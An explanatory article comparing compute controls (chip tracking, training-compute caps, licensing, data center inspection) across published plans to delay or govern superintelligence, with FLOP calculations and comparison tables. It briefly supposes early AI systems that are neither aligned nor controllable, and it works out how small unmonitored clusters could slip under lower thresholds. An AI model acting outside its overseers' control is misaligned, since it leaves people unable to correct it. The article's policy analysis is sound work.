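# Compute controls in published plans for navigating superintelligence

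## What compute controls are and which plans use them

Compute controls are laws, agreements and technical devices that govern the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Governments already use a few of them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra obligations on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train.

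Several published plans for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would go much further. Some would have the United States and China forbid large training runs and let inspectors into data centers, while others would have a government gather the chips for its own project. Other plans rely on technical research and treat chips as a side issue.

### Training, inference and the machines behind them

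A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer sets these parameters by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting them a little at a time to improve the outputs. Inference means using the finished model.

One training run takes far more computation than one chatbot answer, but all the answers together also take a lot. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and development on one side and inference on the other, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, an independent institute that tracks the hardware and growth of AI. In 2024, at least, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A limit on single large runs would therefore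 leave much of a developer's computing unrestricted.

Both jobs consist mostly of huge numbers of multiplications and additions. AI chips are processors built for that arithmetic, and the best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Developers connect thousands of them in data centers, which supply power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion.

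### How to count compute

"Compute" is the processing capacity used to train and run AI. The compute used in a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing the total number of operations in a run with the hardware's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform up to 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

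Real chips never keep up their top speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The fraction of the top speed that they reach is their utilization. The size of a run then follows from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × top speed × utilization × seconds

A cluster of 25,000 A100s running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35 percent utilization performs 25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. These inputs are illustrative, chosen to match Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A tenth of the chips would reach the same total in 900 days, so an inspector who finds a small cluster learns little about the size of a run without also knowing how long the cluster has been running.

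GPT-4's training run is no longer large by current standards. Epoch estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 to train its successor, Grok 4, which is about 24 times the figure for GPT-4. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by the end of 2025 the biggest data center could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, because their developers don't disclose the details, so nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how far the newest systems exceed a proposed limit.

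Even the published compute figures are rough. When a developer discloses neither hardware nor training data, Epoch infers a model's compute from its test scores. In tests on models of known size, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is accurate enough to distinguish 10^25 from 10^26, but it cannot reliably show whether a model near a limit exceeds it.

Stocks of computing hardware are usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. World AI compute stood at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million, with an error range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

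Converting chips to H100-equivalents can understate growth in the capacity to run AI, which is a problem for any plan that limits running AI as well as training it. Epoch AI compares chips by their top speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format, and cautions that real performance depends on the job. Running AI also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which that speed leaves out. Over one recent year, world capacity for running AI agents (systems that work through long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold by Epoch's measure, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

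### Why planners reach for chips

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, and a government could in principle try to control any of these. But data and algorithms are information, so people can easily copy them, and the same is true of a trained model once someone has leaked or stolen its parameters. A chip is a physical object that only one laboratory can have at a time.

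Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because an authority can physically keep users away from the hardware. It is quantifiable in operations, bandwidth and memory. And very few firms produce it. They rate compute high on all four, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability, the two that matter most for policing. Chips are also expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a clandestine project of any scale leaves a financial trail.

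The supply chain is the most striking of these properties. A chip factory uses lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light, to make logic dies, the parts of an AI chip that do the arithmetic. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic dies quickly. A packaging plant then joins the logic dies and memory on one base. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies the makers of these parts.

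| Stage | Firms | Their position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Only manufacturer | Sastry and colleagues |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of world fabrication | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | The three major suppliers | Epoch AI |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Packages the leading AI chips | Epoch AI |
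| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US), Huawei (China) | Large majority of world AI compute | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of finished chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (US) | 71% of world AI compute, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

Some of these choke points are more specific to AI than others. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other logic dies went into phones, personal computers and network equipment. A government that restricted memory or packaging would therefore affect little besides AI, while restricting logic production would also hurt much of the electronics industry.

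Sastry and colleagues note that the concentration could loosen. China has strong reasons to loosen it, and Huawei already runs a data center in Inner Mongolia on its own chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that center's capacity at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A more basic limitation is that chip controls do little to stop small users once a model's parameters have spread, because a single copy runs on a modest amount of hardware. Compute is also a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler point out that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks while some large ones pose few, and that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. They conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter and then test the models above it.

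Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draw a harsher conclusion from the same facts. If controls on training work better than controls on use, governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to police inference too, with far more intrusive methods. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A regulator who can correct mistakes later can accept a crude first filter, but Scher and colleagues do not believe that anyone will be able to correct the mistake of letting someone train a dangerous system.

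### Four kinds of control

Tracking chips means recording who holds them and where, from the factory onward, and does not by itself prohibit anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that locating a chip is often necessary for checking anything else about it. Governments can be confident that no dangerous secret project exists if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else.

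A compute cap bans training or running AI systems above a stated amount of compute. A licensing threshold is milder, since developers may exceed it if they get permission or accept monitoring. Readers may need to check whether a FLOP figure in a plan is a cap or a licensing threshold, because newspaper accounts tend to confuse the two.

Data center oversight monitors how chips are used. Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing, especially when the owner rents it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Light versions of oversight require cloud companies to identify their customers and report unusually large jobs. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first. To make such inspection manageable, a plan may call for chip consolidation, which moves chips to a limited number of declared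 sites and can leave their ownership unchanged.

Concentration puts chips under one owner, a state or group of states that takes control of the compute and builds advanced AI with it. It differs from consolidation, though the two are easily confused because both put many chips in few places. Owning the chips also lets the owner control rivals' access to them. But no higher authority oversees this owner, and unless foreign inspectors are also admitted, concentration gives other countries no assurance and may alarm them.

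### The plans and their authors

Much of the writing on compute only describes instruments. Sastry and colleagues, for example, say explicitly that they prescribe no specific policies. A plan is end-to-end when it sets out a goal, the steps that lead to it, and the end state in which the controls either lapse or become permanent.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues meets that standard. It aims to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, and its steps run from confidence-building measures between governments to a full halt. The halt ends when, among other conditions, research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) has a years-long record of success. The end state is the least defined part of the plan because these conditions "remain open to debate".

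Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Under their proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would track chips, cap training and restrict research, potentially for decades.

ControlAI, a campaign group with the same fear, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, through measures coordinated among countries rather than imposed by a single power.

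Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, rewritten in 2025) opposes systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. His remedies include standard accounting for compute, hard caps enforced through law and hardware, and strict liability for developers.

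The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known in 2025 for the scenario *AI 2027* and released a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It presents the sequel as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments use a joint regulatory regime to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a contributor, calls this regime the plan's linchpin.

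Advocates of a national project worry that a rival state will develop superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, is the best known. Scher and colleagues class his 2024 proposal among plans to race ahead while slowing opponents.

AI developers have mostly written about technical safety, and their central idea is to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues complained in November 2025 that no company had published a detailed plan for doing so.

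Alignment-first writers are independent researchers and AI company staff who start with the technical problem of alignment and ask how much work, by humans or AI systems, would solve it. In their plans, the purpose of slowing AI development, with or without chip controls, is to allow more time for that work.

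## How to tell whether a plan depends on compute controls

To judge how much a plan depends on compute controls, a reader can imagine the plan without any of them, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether its main argument for expecting a safe outcome still holds. The controls are central if the argument fails without them, and supporting if it holds in a weaker form. A mention of chips doesn't show how much a plan depends on the controls, because most plans for superintelligence mention chips somewhere.

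### Taking the controls out

The test requires a clear safety argument, which authors don't always state in one place. It helps to write the argument as one sentence beginning "Under this plan people avoid catastrophe because". For the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the sentence might end "nobody trains a more capable general system until alignment research has succeeded". Without the training cap and the chip tracking, mainly the restrictions on AI research would remain. Developers could then keep building stronger systems by running known methods on more chips, so the compute controls are central.

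Compute controls are central to a plan if it cannot work without them, even if they are not enough on their own. Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one still allows progress through the other. Their argument therefore fails without the research restrictions, just as it fails without the compute controls.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* combines hard compute caps with strict liability for developers. Without the caps, liability alone would have to prevent the dangerous systems. It might deter a company that feared a lawsuit, but it would do little to deter one that expected to succeed, and no one could collect damages after extinction. The caps are therefore central to this plan too, although liability would still be useful against smaller harms.

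A plan that passes the test without any compute controls can still be weak. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions behind the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. Even if each condition is probably true, it is much less likely that all eight are. A condition is safer if there is an alternative to it. For example, Google's plan can work if it is possible to align the "bootstrapper" AI, or if misalignment is easy to spot. A reader can likewise check whether a plan contains anything that could replace a compute control if it fails.

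### Questions to ask about a control

If the test shows that a plan needs compute controls, the next step is to identify what the plan would control. It could be the chips themselves, the size of training runs, the uses of a data center or the sale of hardware abroad, and each type of control fails in its own way. A cap on training runs fails if someone hides enough chips. An export ban fails if smugglers get around it or the target country learns to make its own chips. A proposal can also limit how companies divide their compute, without limiting the number of chips or the size of a run. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo supports limits of this kind, for example 80 percent for serving customers and 20 percent for research and development.

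The same control can also serve different purposes depending on who enforces it. For example, *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (Nick Marsh, 2025) proposes that the US government start a chip registry, the database behind chip tracking, on its own, using its intelligence agencies abroad and its legal powers to demand information at home. The US could use this registry to learn where the chips are, but the registry would give China no reason to believe that the US was keeping an agreement unless China could check it, perhaps against a registry of its own.

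How long a control must last depends heavily on the rest of the plan. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short to solve alignment if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy, human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed would solve it in a few years. Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on AI researchers, because early systems may be neither aligned nor controllable. They therefore plan for a much longer halt, and say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

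A reader can then compare the time a plan needs with the time its controls can realistically last. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two. Agreements break down. The START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons together lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country could also train a military AI on chips hidden from inspectors, and the AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, until ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous system. If Alexander is right, any plan that needs its controls to hold for several decades has a serious problem.

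### The ladder from Plan A to Plan D

Political will largely determines which compute controls are possible. The AI Futures Project represents this with a ladder of plans labeled A to D, with the most government cooperation in Plan A. Marsh, a visiting fellow who worked closely with the project, described the version it used internally in 2025. The project then redrew the ladder for its scenario *AI 2040*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also works with the ladder, is one of the scenario's six authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

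Someone who prefers Plan A may still have to prepare for Plan C because no government is willing to do more. Marsh considered Plans C and D the most likely and Plan A the least likely. *AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent.

In both the 2025 version and *AI 2040*, Plan A is a US–China agreement to slow AI development. Each country needs to know that the other isn't training models beyond the agreed limits. Compute controls are central to the plan because they provide that assurance, and without them the agreement would rest on trust that neither side has.

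In Plan B, the US government is committed but has no strong agreement with China. It builds a lead of at least a year and uses that time to have AI systems do alignment research. Compute controls have to help create this lead, so the government could gather chips at home, deny them to China, or sabotage Chinese data centers. Marsh is wary of such measures because they could provoke China and make a later agreement less likely.

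Whether these controls are central to Plan B depends on where the lead comes from. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a government that wants a one-year lead needs about six more months. Better protection against model theft might supply part of this, but if the rest has to come from controls on chips, Plan B fails the removal test. The same question applies to Aschenbrenner's national project.

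Plan C in the 2025 version has little government involvement. One or more companies that are somewhat concerned about alignment gather as much compute as they can, hoping to get far enough ahead to slow down later. No outside authority controls their compute. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* discusses an imaginary developer, Magma, in roughly this position, and does not directly apply to governments.

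In Plan D, companies race and the leading company isn't concerned about alignment, although a handful of its employees work on it. The plan has hardly any compute controls to remove, and whatever safety it provides depends on how much those employees can achieve.

The 2026 version moves the phrase "burn the lead" from Plan B to Plan C. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan C now includes regulation, kept mild enough to delay the United States by no more than a few months so that it still beats China. Plan B adds escalation to this, possibly including sabotage of Chinese AI. Marsh's Plan B already included sabotage, so the larger change is in Plan C, which used to depend on the companies. The date of any text that mentions "Plan C" therefore matters, because only the later version gives the government a substantial role.

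The new version also adds Plan S, for shutting AI development down, which is close to the agreement by Scher and colleagues. Plans B, C and D can now each be a fallback if negotiations with China fail. In the authors' short scenarios for these plans, the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. This is in effect the removal test applied to their own Plan A, since without verification there is no agreement and the race continues.

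### The plans compared

The role in the table is the result of the removal test. The lifetime is how long the controls would have to work for the plan to succeed.

| Plan | Goal | Compute measure | Role | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Postpone superintelligence until it is safe | Training cap, chip tracking | Central | Possibly decades |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prevent superintelligence | Compute-based licenses and limits | Central | At least 20 years |
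| *Keep the Future Human* | Prevent AI that is highly intelligent, general and autonomous | Hard caps in law and hardware | Central | No fixed end |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | Chip tracking, audited data centers | Central | A decade or two |
| Plan B | Build a US lead and spend it on safety | Gathering chips, denying them to China | Central if chips supply the lead | At least a year |
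| Aschenbrenner's national project | Stay ahead of rival states | Compute under state control | Central if chips supply the lead | As long as the race |
| Plan C | Spend a small lead on safety | Mild regulation or a company's own stockpile | Supporting | Months |
| Plan D | Reach superintelligence first | Little or none | None | None |
| Developers' safety plans | Align AI with the help of AI | A side issue | Supporting | Not stated |

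The plans meant to last longest are also the ones in which compute controls are central. This makes sense because authors who expect alignment to take decades need a way to hold back AI development for that long. But these plans would suffer most if the controls stopped working early.

### When chip tracking only makes another rule enforceable

Plan A is harder to classify than its row in the table suggests. Its main safety measure is a ceiling on AI capabilities, which the United States and China raise together. Tracking chips does not by itself make anyone safer, so it could be seen as supporting the ceiling rather than as central to the plan.

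The removal test gives a different result here. Without tracking, either government could train a system above the ceiling in a data center that the other didn't know about. The plan also requires developers to publish what goes on in their frontier training centers, but that would not reveal a secret one. Asking owners to declare their chips voluntarily would not help much either. Scher and colleagues expect each country would assume the other was hiding some. The ceiling would then be only a promise between governments that don't trust each other, and Alexander says any workable agreement cannot rely on trust.

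Chip tracking is central to Plan A because the ceiling cannot be enforced without it. Spies and whistleblowers might expose a secret project even without chip tracking, and Scher and colleagues include both among their methods. But a government that holds back its own AI development needs to be confident that its rival is doing the same, and the absence of whistleblowers is weak evidence of that.

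Plan A also has a supporting compute control, which limits how fast each country's stock of chips may grow. By 2032 the American limit is 5 billion H100-equivalents, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. That is about 250 times the world's stock in May 2026, so the plan clearly doesn't rely on a scarcity of chips to keep AI below the ceiling. Without the growth limit, inspectors could still enforce the ceiling, but the balance between the two countries would be less secure, and a collapse of the agreement would be more dangerous because both would resume the race with more chips. When a plan contains several compute controls, it helps to imagine removing each one separately as well as all of them together.

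### When a plan would go ahead without its export controls

Suppose a government wants to keep its lead over China and use the extra time for alignment research. It calls for export controls on AI chips but intends to continue even if the controls fail or a later administration drops them. Export controls look like a supporting measure in this plan, because the government says it can manage without them.

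But a government's willingness to continue without export controls doesn't mean its safety argument still holds. Suppose its lead is twelve months with the controls and six without. If the alignment work takes four months, either lead is long enough, and the controls are supporting. If it takes ten, only the longer lead is enough, so the safety argument depends on the controls and they are central, even if the government would go ahead without them. Whether the controls are central therefore depends on how long alignment will take, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo thinks it will probably take more than a year, in which case the lead would be too short even with the controls.

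Export controls can also help one plan and harm another. Marsh thinks controls on AI chips are probably useful for Plan B if superintelligence is close, because they deny China a significant amount of compute. He sees two drawbacks for Plan A. The controls encourage smuggling, which leaves more chips in places inspectors don't know about, and they push China to build its own chip industry, which makes later export controls less effective. The policies Kokotajlo would like to see soon include "enforcing or repealing export controls". Since he would accept either, he is not relying on the controls to keep China behind. For Plan A, then, removing the export controls might even strengthen the safety argument.

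## Setting a numerical limit on AI training

A plan that bans large training runs needs a numerical threshold, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. The strictest drafts ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than developers used to train some models that anyone can now download. Aguirre would start at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. These authors mostly agree about what the dangers are, but disagree about how close the danger is and what else would prevent it.

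### Why the drafts count operations

A ban would ideally name the abilities that make an AI system dangerous. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that developers only learn what a model can do after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. A compute limit is harder to break by accident because developers can estimate a run's compute before it begins. Inspectors who monitor the chips can also check the total for themselves.

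Arms control treaties have also used numerical limits. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A specific figure avoids disputes over what counts as a "large" test.

MIRI gives two reasons why a cap can't be calculated from "scaling laws", which relate the compute in a training run to the model's errors in predicting text it hasn't seen. The prediction error doesn't show whether a model can do AI research or help build a weapon, so someone would first have to link the error to a test and the test to real-world ability. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. If a halt froze them, predictions might become more reliable, but negotiators have to choose the cap before then.

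### MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit for post-training would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is any further training after a model's main run, such as training it on chosen examples to specialize it or rewarding it for solving problems.

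A developer who wants to train in the monitored band first gives the agreement's technical body all the code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Training can start only once both sides have agreed in writing. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

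MIRI's team chose 10^24 because it would rather stop too early than too late when nobody can tell how far away the danger is and a mistake could be irreversible. The team wrote in late 2025 that the frontier models of the time weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside the companies.

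The team also allowed for the agreement taking effect one to two years later, using an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the start of the agreement would achieve what 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieved at the time of writing. That range includes the training compute of two models that Scher and colleagues use for comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). The cap would therefore have allowed new models of roughly the same ability as these two, even though it is lower than the compute used to train them. MIRI adds that recent progress appears to be faster than threefold a year.

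The team calls its limit a gamble. Governments that adopted it would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. They would also be betting that secret research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough, since nobody would monitor runs below that size. The agreement's research restrictions are meant to make this second bet safer.

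Because the cap is below the frontier, some existing models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 of them in mid-2025. Many have public parameters, so no authority could take them back. The draft lets people keep using these models and treats any new training of them as post-training, subject to the 10^23 limit. For example, someone could modify gpt-oss-120B using up to one-fiftieth of the compute used to train it.

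There are exceptions for work that the technical body's director-general considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Developers doing such work could exceed even the 10^24 cap, under supervision. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

### What sixteen chips can do

A cap on training means little if people can break it on hardware that nobody monitors. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40 percent utilization, sixteen of them running for a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) would perform

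16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

At this rate, the cluster would need about five years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues estimate only two years, assuming 50 percent utilization and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast. Their draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer can't get around the limit by using less precise arithmetic. MIRI calls a 730-day run unprecedentedly long and thinks inspectors might detect it.

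The hardware rule does much less to protect the lower limits. Sixteen chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week on the faster assumptions and 18 days on the slower ones. Scher and colleagues accept that people could do such runs on undeclared chips. Reaching the post-training limit of 10^23 would take between ten weeks and six months, and a determined group could easily wait that long. The rule therefore makes it impractical to train a new large model in secret, but it is less of an obstacle to secretly improving an old one.

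### Two other drafts with the same ban

Two years earlier, Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed banning training runs above 10^24 in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). GPT-4's training had already exceeded that limit about twentyfold. Miotti's regulated band begins at 10^21, ten times lower than MIRI's. Developers in that band would have to show that they followed safeguards such as information security rules and outside audits.

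Miotti makes no exception for existing models. His treaty obliges governments to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit. Read literally, the treaty would have shut down GPT-4 and made it illegal to keep a copy. It would also have been hard to enforce against models with public parameters, so MIRI's more lenient rule is more realistic.

Miotti would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they take to train. This ban would still apply if the 10^24 limit turned out to be too high to prevent such systems. However, someone would have to decide which systems count as human-level, and a developer might not know whether its system does until after training.

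His definition of FLOP counts 32-bit operations, but developers now commonly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the treaty would need a conversion rule. If negotiators converted in proportion to the number of bits, a developer using 8-bit numbers could perform four times the number of operations stated in the cap.

The other draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same limits as the agreement by Scher and colleagues (10^24 for training, 10^23 for post-training and 10^22 for monitoring) but gives the decisions to a broader international agency. Exceptions need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council. If the agency doesn't respond to a proposed run within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline. A slow agency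 could let a risky run through by accident. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this by requiring written approval, but it lets either superpower block the other's medium-sized runs for reasons unrelated to safety.

The two drafts also differ over who can change the limits. In both, the director-general can immediately tighten a limit for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. Keeping the change after that requires a majority of the council in the book's draft. Scher and colleagues require the consent of both the United States and China, so either government could let an emergency reduction lapse or block an increase. Miotti leaves revisions to a conference in Geneva that would meet at least once a year.

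### ControlAI's phases and licenses

*A Narrow Path* divides its program into three phases. In Phase 0, countries immediately pass laws and create institutions to prevent the development of AI nobody can control. ControlAI expects these measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years if countries carry them out properly. In Phase 1, countries create international institutions so that the controls withstand rogue developers and rivalry between states. In Phase 2, researchers work out how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people can eventually build much more powerful systems and keep control of them.

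The plan's executive summary describes the phases without compute figures. In a separate policy brief, ControlAI proposes a training license for models above 10^25 FLOP and a compute license for cloud providers and data centers above 10^17 FLOP per second. To get a training license, a developer must present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risks are unacceptable. The British version also describes an application license, intended to ensure that modified versions of an approved model still meet the safety rules.

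A data center just below the licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s, would need about eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. Developers therefore could not easily train a model that needs a license in a data center that doesn't have one.

But both figures are licensing thresholds, so how much they slow AI development depends on how often the regulator refuses a license. A regulator that approved every competent application would not hold back superintelligence for 20 years. The length of the pause therefore depends more on the regulator's standards and the other measures in Phase 0 than on the 10^25 threshold.

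### Aguirre's limits on training and running AI

In *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes capping the total compute behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. The speed cap is the top speed of about 100,000 H100s working as one system. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

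In his example of how to introduce the caps, the US government first asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't do the same. Within about a year, developers register their large runs and chip makers build controls into their chips. An international agency then takes over oversight, and can lower the limit if algorithms improve or raise it if developers can guarantee safety.

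The total is harder to calculate than in the other drafts, because Aguirre wants to count everything that contributed to a model. He calls his method a "compute causal graph" in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. The calculation starts from an output, such as a chatbot's answer, and works backward. It includes every computation where a different result could have changed the output, from preparing the data to training, fine-tuning and running the model. If another AI model wrote some of the training data, the computations behind that model count as well. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the material.

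Suppose a developer trains a large model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, uses another 5 × 10^25 to generate practice problems with it, and then trains a small model on these problems with 3 × 10^24. Companies would normally report the small model's compute as 3 × 10^24. Aguirre's rule adds all three amounts, which gives 6.53 × 10^26, more than 200 times as much. If the developer also uses text from a second large model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the total passes the cap of 10^27, and the small model would be illegal even though each training run was under the cap.

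Trial models don't count if people look at them and discard them. This keeps the accounting manageable, but it leaves out many of a developer's experiments.

Chatbot text on the web is harder to account for, because a developer who trains on web pages will pick up some of it and, on a strict reading, would have to add the training compute of every chatbot that wrote it. An accounting standard could exempt text that provably existed before chatbots became common, but newer text would still be hard to trace. Aguirre wants a standards organization to write the detailed rules, and would at first accept good-faith estimates every three months.

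### The limits on one scale

The table lists the limits and some known models in order of training compute. It also shows how long each amount would take on 16 H100s and on 100,000 H100s, at the speed and utilization used in the five-year calculation.

| FLOP | Limit or model | Draft or developer | On 16 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Regulation begins | Miotti | 2 days | 25 seconds |
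| 10^22 | Monitoring begins | Scher and colleagues, If Anyone Builds It | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 | Ban on post-training | Scher and colleagues, If Anyone Builds It | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | Ban on training | Scher and colleagues, If Anyone Builds It, Miotti | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 years | 28 hours |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | 25 years | 35 hours |
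| 10^25 | Training license | ControlAI | 50 years | 3 days |
| 10^25 | Registration | Keep the Future Human | 50 years | 3 days |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 100 years | 6 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | xAI | 2,500 years | 5 months |
| 10^27 | Ban on training | Keep the Future Human | 5,000 years | 9.5 months |

Scher and colleagues set their cap below the current frontier because they expect the dangerous level of capability to be somewhere above it but don't know how far. If the next generation of models might be able to automate AI research, a cap above the frontier would allow someone to train the kind of system the agreement is meant to prevent. They only want to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, but they note that a government worried mainly about job losses might want a cap so low that no new model could outperform the existing ones.

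Aguirre chose 10^27 partly because it was larger than any training run at the time. A cap above the frontier makes sense if people will get some warning, because developers would register models from 10^25 upward and the authorities could lower the cap when those models began to look dangerous. Yet Aguirre also writes that it is dangerous to develop systems first and decide afterwards whether they are unsafe. The two views are compatible because the cap is mainly meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and he doesn't expect it to stop every dangerous system. He says that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent disruptive human-level AI unless it is quite low. He would also require developers to get a safety plan approved before training a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system, even below the cap, and would hold them strictly liable for harm.

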